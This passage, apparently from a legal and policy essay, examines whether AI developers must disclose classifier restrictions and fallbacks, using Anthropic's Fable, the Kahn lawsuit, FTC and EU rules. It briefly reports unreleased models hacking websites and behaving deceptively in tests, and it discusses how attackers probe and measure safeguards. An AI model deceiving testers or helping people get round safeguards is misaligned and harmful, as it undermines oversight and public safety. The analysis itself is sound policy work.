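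Anthropic could have replied that it expected the limit to affect very little traffic, but this doesn't help much if the FTC looks at the affected group. Its better argument would have been that it had disclosed the limit in its system card, because the FTC takes account of customers' expertise and people who build language models read system cards. But even an engineer who had read the card could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

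The FTC is also more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products want repeat customers. A visible fallback fits that description reasonably well, since customers see it happen and those who pay by the token can stop buying the same day. A hidden limit doesn't fit, because customers can't detect it and so can't evaluate it.

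An FTC case would still have been unlikely, because Anthropic abandoned the limit within two days and few customers can have lost much. Only the FTC can enforce this federal law, so customers who want to sue for deception have to use state law or contract law.

### The closest lawsuit

The closest reported case concerns how much subscribers could use Claude, not which requests it would answer. In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, subscribers Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith objected to the advertising for Anthropic's Max plans, in which Anthropic promised "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. Max subscribers got five or 20 times as much usage in each five-hour session, but their weekly limits were not five or 20 times higher.

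The plaintiffs calculated that, for the model Sonnet 4, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave six times. Pro costs up to $20 a month, so as advertised, a $200 subscriber would pay ten times as much for 20 times the usage, or half the price per unit. If the plaintiffs are right, a $200 subscriber who used the whole weekly allowance paid about 67% more per unit than on Pro.

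Anthropic replied that the plaintiffs had ignored the wording of its promises, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed the main claims to continue. He reasoned that customers could plausibly understand the promise to cover the whole month because they pay by the month. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, reports that the judge was unimpressed by an explanation "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

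Tse has not found that Anthropic misled anyone. At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, and courts rarely dismiss this kind of case so early. Still, his reasoning would apply to a fallback that a seller mentioned only on a distant help page. It would matter less for Fable's biology and security restrictions, because Anthropic described them in its launch announcement and now describes them on its product page.

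The case also shows that consumers have a claim that business buyers lack. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act protects people who buy for personal use. Smith's claim under that law survived, but Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude personally, so Tse dismissed his claim and let him try again. A drug company that buys Fable for its laboratory could not sue under this law. Both plaintiffs may continue with their claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, which do not depend on personal use.

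### Misrepresentation and warranty

American contract law has a similar test for misrepresentation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a false statement is material if it would be likely to lead a reasonable person to agree to the contract, or if the seller knows it would be likely to lead this particular buyer to agree.

The second situation helps customers with unusual needs. Suppose a chemist tells a salesperson that her company wants Fable for drug design, and the salesperson replies that Fable will handle it. Most customers wouldn't care about drug design, but the seller knows that this one does. If the answer was wrong and the company reasonably relied on it, the company may be able to cancel the contract.

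Silence is harder to challenge because the Restatement treats it as a false statement only in certain cases, such as when the seller knows that an earlier statement would mislead without a further fact. A company would be in this position if it advertised its model's skill at building AI systems and then secretly weakened answers on that subject. It would have a stronger defence if it had made no claim about the subject.

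Business contracts often weaken these claims by stating that the written agreement replaces everything said before. The chemist's company may then struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on a salesperson's promise that isn't in the contract. Courts are usually more sympathetic to consumers on this point.

A warranty is a promise about what a product is or does. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted with variations, a seller of goods can create one by stating a fact about the product or describing it, even without using the word "warranty". The Code also automatically adds a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, which sellers can disclaim and usually do. A specific claim, such as a fallback rate below 5%, is more likely to be a warranty than a boast that the model is the best in the world.

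These warranty rules were written for goods, and a model that runs on the seller's computers looks more like a service. Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under California's consumer statute, but that leaves open whether the Commercial Code applies. A customer who downloads a model's weights might have a better argument that it bought goods, although developers often release such models without any promises.

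Lawyers also use "material" to describe a breach serious enough to let the other side end the contract. This is a stricter test than whether a term influenced the purchase. A software team whose fallback rate rises from 2% to 5% has lost little of what it paid for. A security team whose rate rises from 10% to 60% has a stronger case for ending the contract, but it must still identify a promise that the seller broke.

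### When the seller tightens a restriction later

Deception law mostly concerns what the seller says at the time of the sale. If Anthropic accurately describes Fable in May and adds a classifier in June, the May description does not become deceptive. It would have been deceptive if Anthropic had promised that the safeguards would not change, or had concealed that it had already decided to add the classifier.

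The FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that Orkin, a pest control company, had acted unfairly by raising annual fees in about 207,000 contracts that promised a fixed fee. Orkin lost because it had made that promise, whereas AI developers generally avoid promising that their safeguards will stay the same.

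The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable at the end of June would probably pass this test. It interrupted more routine coding, but customers who paid by the token could leave immediately. Those who had paid for a year could not leave so easily, though Fable was off the market at the time and the new classifier helped bring it back. A seller that tightened its filters to save money and called it a safety measure would have a much weaker case.

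The *Kahn* plaintiffs have already tried a similar argument. Tate (2026) reports in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* that Anthropic introduced weekly limits months after the Max plans went on sale. The plaintiffs claimed that tightening usage limits during a billing period was unfair, but Constantin reports that Tse rejected the claim. The plaintiffs may amend the claims he dismissed, but his decision is still discouraging for a subscriber who objects to a new safety classifier, since protecting the public is a better reason for a restriction than rationing computing power.

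Changing the written terms raises a different legal issue from changing how the model behaves. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a telephone customer was not bound by new terms that the company had merely posted on its website, because customers don't have to keep checking a seller's site for changes. The ruling would help a customer if a seller quietly rewrote its rules on data storage, but probably not if it adjusted a classifier under a term that already allowed updates.

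The FTC gave a similar warning about data in *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024), which was aimed at AI companies, among others. The FTC objected to companies telling consumers about looser data practices only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable was neither surreptitious nor retroactive, because Anthropic announced it at launch and customers could avoid it by staying with Opus.

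Customers also complain about changes that have nothing to do with safety. Goldman recalls a wave of complaints earlier in 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse. A worse answer harms the customer equally whether it comes from a safeguard, a cost saving or a mistake. The seller's reason matters mainly when a court weighs the benefits of the change.

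### What European consumers can demand

EU law gives consumers clearer rights than American law does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids sellers from omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission.

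The directive covers decisions to keep a product as well as decisions to buy it. A subscriber who might have cancelled after learning that Fable was weakening some answers could object even if the limit began after they subscribed. Anthropic's hidden limit probably mattered too little to the average consumer to meet the directive's test. But if a practice targets a particular group, the directive's test, like the FTC's, can be applied to the average member of that group.

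Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a seller that supplies a digital service over time may make changes beyond those needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The seller must also tell the consumer clearly about the change and may not charge for it. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's use of the service, the seller must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

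For example, a consumer in Lyon pays €240 for a year of an AI service and uses it to study virology. After five months, the seller adds a classifier that blocks most virology questions. If the consumer leaves, the seller should refund €140 for the remaining seven months. The same change does no real harm to a subscriber who uses the service to write letters, so it gives that subscriber no right to leave.

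These rules work badly for urgent security fixes. A developer that has just learned of a jailbreak can't sensibly give weeks of notice before blocking it. It might argue that the fix needs no advance notice because it is necessary to keep the service lawful and safe. That argument is reasonable but seems untested.

A business buyer gets much less protection. The 2019 directive does not cover the Frankfurt bank, although EU countries may extend similar protection to small companies. A separate EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, and some national laws go further. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms in contracts between businesses. Beyond that, the bank has to rely on its contract and the financial rules it must follow.

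### What AI laws make developers disclose

Some newer laws require AI developers to describe their models whether or not anyone has been misled. The most useful one for business buyers is Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers to maintain up-to-date documentation and give it to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems.

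The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence and technical requirements for use. It does not mention classifiers, fallback models or how often requests are blocked.

A developer could supply everything on that list and still leave out what a customer most needs to know. Suppose a company builds a research assistant for drug designers on Fable. The Usage Policy allows its work, but the classifiers block much of it. If the documentation contained only the policy, the company would wrongly expect the model to do all of that work. The general duty to explain limitations therefore seems to require the developer to disclose the fallback too, even though the annex does not.

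The duty covers the model, and a classifier is technically a separate system. A developer might raise this distinction in reply, but it is not very convincing when the developer sells Fable only with the classifier. The Act also protects trade secrets, so a developer could describe what the classifier blocks without revealing how it works.

The duty benefits companies that build AI systems, not people who only use them. The online shop would be entitled to the documentation if it built a customer service assistant on Fable, but not if its staff only used Fable to write emails. Open-source models with public weights are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, developers should normally answer a request for further necessary information within 14 days.

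California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers part of the gap by requiring developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

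That wording clearly covers Anthropic's published rules and probably covers the subject filters, since they apply to every Fable customer. But a developer has to publish a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. Changing a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so it may not count as a substantial modification. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, so it doesn't cover a very capable model trained with fewer, whatever restrictions that model carries.

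New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. These duties help outsiders judge whether a developer controls dangerous abilities, but they are a poor guide to which model will answer a chemist's questions, and a developer could comply without publishing a fallback rate.

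### The Trade Commission's inquiries

American regulators have so far worried more about weak safeguards than about ones that block too much. The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation became public on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House.

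On 14 October, the FTC sent both companies demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies also received demands for testimony.

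The FTC can use the companies' marketing and internal records to compare what they said about their safeguards with how the safeguards worked. Its authority covers misleading claims and the way companies charge, so it could also look at whether customers knew when they were paying for a weaker model's answers, though there is no public sign that it is doing so. A series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests reportedly prompted the inquiry.

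State attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same day the FTC sent its demands. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A seller can thus be accused both of having weaker safeguards than it claimed and of blocking more than it disclosed, and the safest response to both is to describe the safeguards accurately.

The investigation may also change the products. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, so such changes seem more likely to add restrictions than to remove them. Disclosure would then matter more to customers who do legitimate work in restricted subjects.

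### When sellers reveal quality without being told to

A law may be unnecessary if sellers disclose their restrictions anyway. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why they might. Suppose five security models are identical except that their fallback rates are 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Buyers would pay $100, $90, $80, $70 and $60 for them if they knew the rates. If nobody publishes a rate, buyers can't tell the models apart and will pay the average, $80, for each.

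The seller with no fallbacks then has a reason to publish its rate and charge $100. The average value of the remaining four falls to $75, so the seller with a 10% rate publishes too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller hasn't published, and buyers correctly infer that its rate is the highest.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that sellers can measure and publish their rates for free. If doing so costs $8 per sale, the best three sellers still publish. The seller with a 30% rate would keep only $62 per sale if it published. If it and the worst seller both stay silent, buyers pay $65 for either model, the average of $70 and $60, so it prefers silence. Buyers then can't tell those two models apart.

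Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough to account for this. If buyers in the earlier example treated every model whose seller stayed silent as average, the worst seller could charge $80 for a product worth $60.

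Food labels show the same pattern. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in New York before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, while most high-fat ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Voluntary labeling had left buyers too optimistic about the high-fat dressings.

AI models satisfy the assumptions even less well than salad dressing does. A model has no single fallback rate in the way that a dressing has a single fat content. The rate can be 1% for a lawyer and nearly 100% for a virologist, and sellers can choose whether to count sessions, tasks or tokens. A high rate may also come from a safeguard that protects the public, so a seller that publishes it may be penalized for being careful.

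Anthropic's disclosures roughly match what this theory predicts. It volunteered an overall rate that looked good, and it deserves credit for openly discouraging biologists from using Fable. It did not publish rates by profession, some of which would have looked much worse. It also left the hidden limit out of its launch announcement, though it would have included a favourable feature there. Competition has therefore produced some disclosure, but not enough for a security team to compare Fable with GPT-6.2 Astra without running its own test.

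### The case for treating restrictions as material

Restrictions affect what a customer gets, what it costs and whether it will still be available next month. The FTC already presumes that facts of this kind are important. A buyer who compares two models only by benchmark score and price misses information that can reverse the choice, as the security team's example shows.

The critics of Fable's hidden limit made nearly this argument, though not in legal terms. According to Goldman, they believed that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limit could also hurt people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. If he was right, the limit also affected buyers who had no reason to think a rule about frontier language models applied to them.

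Anthropic accepted part of the argument when it reversed its policy. Willison quotes its statement to customers: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Anthropic was describing good practice, not admitting that the law required it. The statement also concerns notice when a block occurs, but a customer deciding whether to buy needs the information earlier.

Disclosure would help the public as well as the buyer, because it would lead to better safeguards. If customers could compare false positives, developers would have a reason to compete on the accuracy of their classifiers. At present, a developer that halves its false positives gets little credit from people who have never used the product, because they can't see the improvement. This may be the best argument for disclosure, though none of the critics Goldman quotes makes it.

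### The case against

The main argument against disclosure is that attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, which is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding its limit. Publishing the exact rules would make probing easier still. An attacker who knows that a classifier flags a request after three suspicious steps will stop at two and open another account.

This is a good argument against publishing the detection rule, but a poor one against publishing how often legitimate customers are blocked, because an attacker can already measure a block rate to within about five percentage points with 400 test requests. Publishing the average would save the attacker a little money and reveal almost nothing about how to get past the classifier.

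Some statistics would help attackers, though. If a developer reported that its classifier catches 99% of requests to attack web browsers but only 60% of requests to attack factory equipment, attackers would know to concentrate on factory equipment. Developers should therefore publish how often they block legitimate work, but share how often they miss dangerous requests only with regulators and trusted testers.

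The second problem is speed. If the law required the customer's consent to every classifier change, developers would have to leave known gaps open while they waited for it. Requiring only notice on the day of the change would avoid this.

Liability to subscribers could also discourage developers from tightening their safeguards. Suppose a fix would prevent $10 million of expected harm to strangers, but would make the service worth $2 less that month to each of a million subscribers. The fix is worth making, since its total cost to subscribers is only $2 million. But if the developer expects to bear only 10% of the harm, the fix saves it $1 million, and a law that made it refund the full $2 million would give it a reason not to make the fix.

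A right to cancel and get a refund would discourage the fix less. If 5% of subscribers care enough to cancel and each gets back $10 for unused time, the developer pays $500,000 and still gains from making the fix. The customers who lose most can leave, and the developer doesn't have to compensate those who hardly notice the change. No participant in the June dispute appears to have made this argument about liability publicly, but it follows from the fact that developers bear only part of the harm their models cause.

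A more general objection is that few buyers read disclosures. Anthropic already publishes system cards of several hundred pages, and buyers might ignore another page of figures. This is a reason to make the information short and comparable, but not a strong reason to omit it, because testers, journalists and purchasing departments can use the figures on behalf of people who never read them.

### Disclosing the effect but not the detection rule

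These objections leave room for a middle position, in which a developer would disclose which subjects it restricts, what happens to a blocked request, how often it blocks legitimate users, and when it changes any of these, but would keep the detection rule secret. No one in the public debate seems to have proposed exactly this combination, although Besanson's call for developers to disclose how their tiers work and Anthropic's practice since June both come close.

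SB 53 already uses the same principle for safety reports. A developer may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for usage restrictions would let a regulator check later whether a developer had used security as an excuse to hide an ordinary defect.

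Anthropic's help page for Fable shows how far one developer already goes.

| Information | What Anthropic's help page tells Fable customers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Offensive security, much of biology, some work on frontier language models, extracting the model's reasoning | Little |
| Effect on service | Which Opus model answers, what the customer pays, and which requests get no answer | Little |
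| Frequency | "High fallback rates" for security work | Measured rates for different kinds of legitimate work |
| Changes | The date of the August update to the biology classifier | A full, dated list of changes |
| Detection rule | Not disclosed | Nothing a buyer needs |

Frequency is the hardest item to supply. Anthropic can't tell a hospital in advance how often the restrictions will affect its work, but it could publish rates for a few typical jobs, such as reviewing code, responding to a computer break-in, teaching school biology and designing drugs. An independent tester could run the same private set of tasks on every major model.

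Anthropic's own test of defensive security sessions shows that such measurement is possible, but customers could compare results only if other developers tested the same kinds of work. A single company has little reason to publish its figures first if its rivals can stay silent and let buyers assume the best, as the salad dressing makers did. The law could solve this by requiring every developer to publish the same few figures.

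The hidden limit would fail this standard however narrow it was, because it gave customers no sign that it was affecting their answers, while even a frequent fallback would pass if it were visible. Developers could still quickly restrict what they think is dangerous, but they couldn't sell the restricted model as the unrestricted one.

For business buyers, Article 53 already provides the best legal basis for disclosure. The European Commission could state that a "good understanding" of a model's limitations includes knowing its fallbacks and roughly how often they occur. Consumers could get the same information if the FTC stated that a fallback affecting a substantial share of a group's work is presumptively material to that group. Both steps would mostly apply existing principles to a new product, without requiring developers to reveal how their classifiers work.
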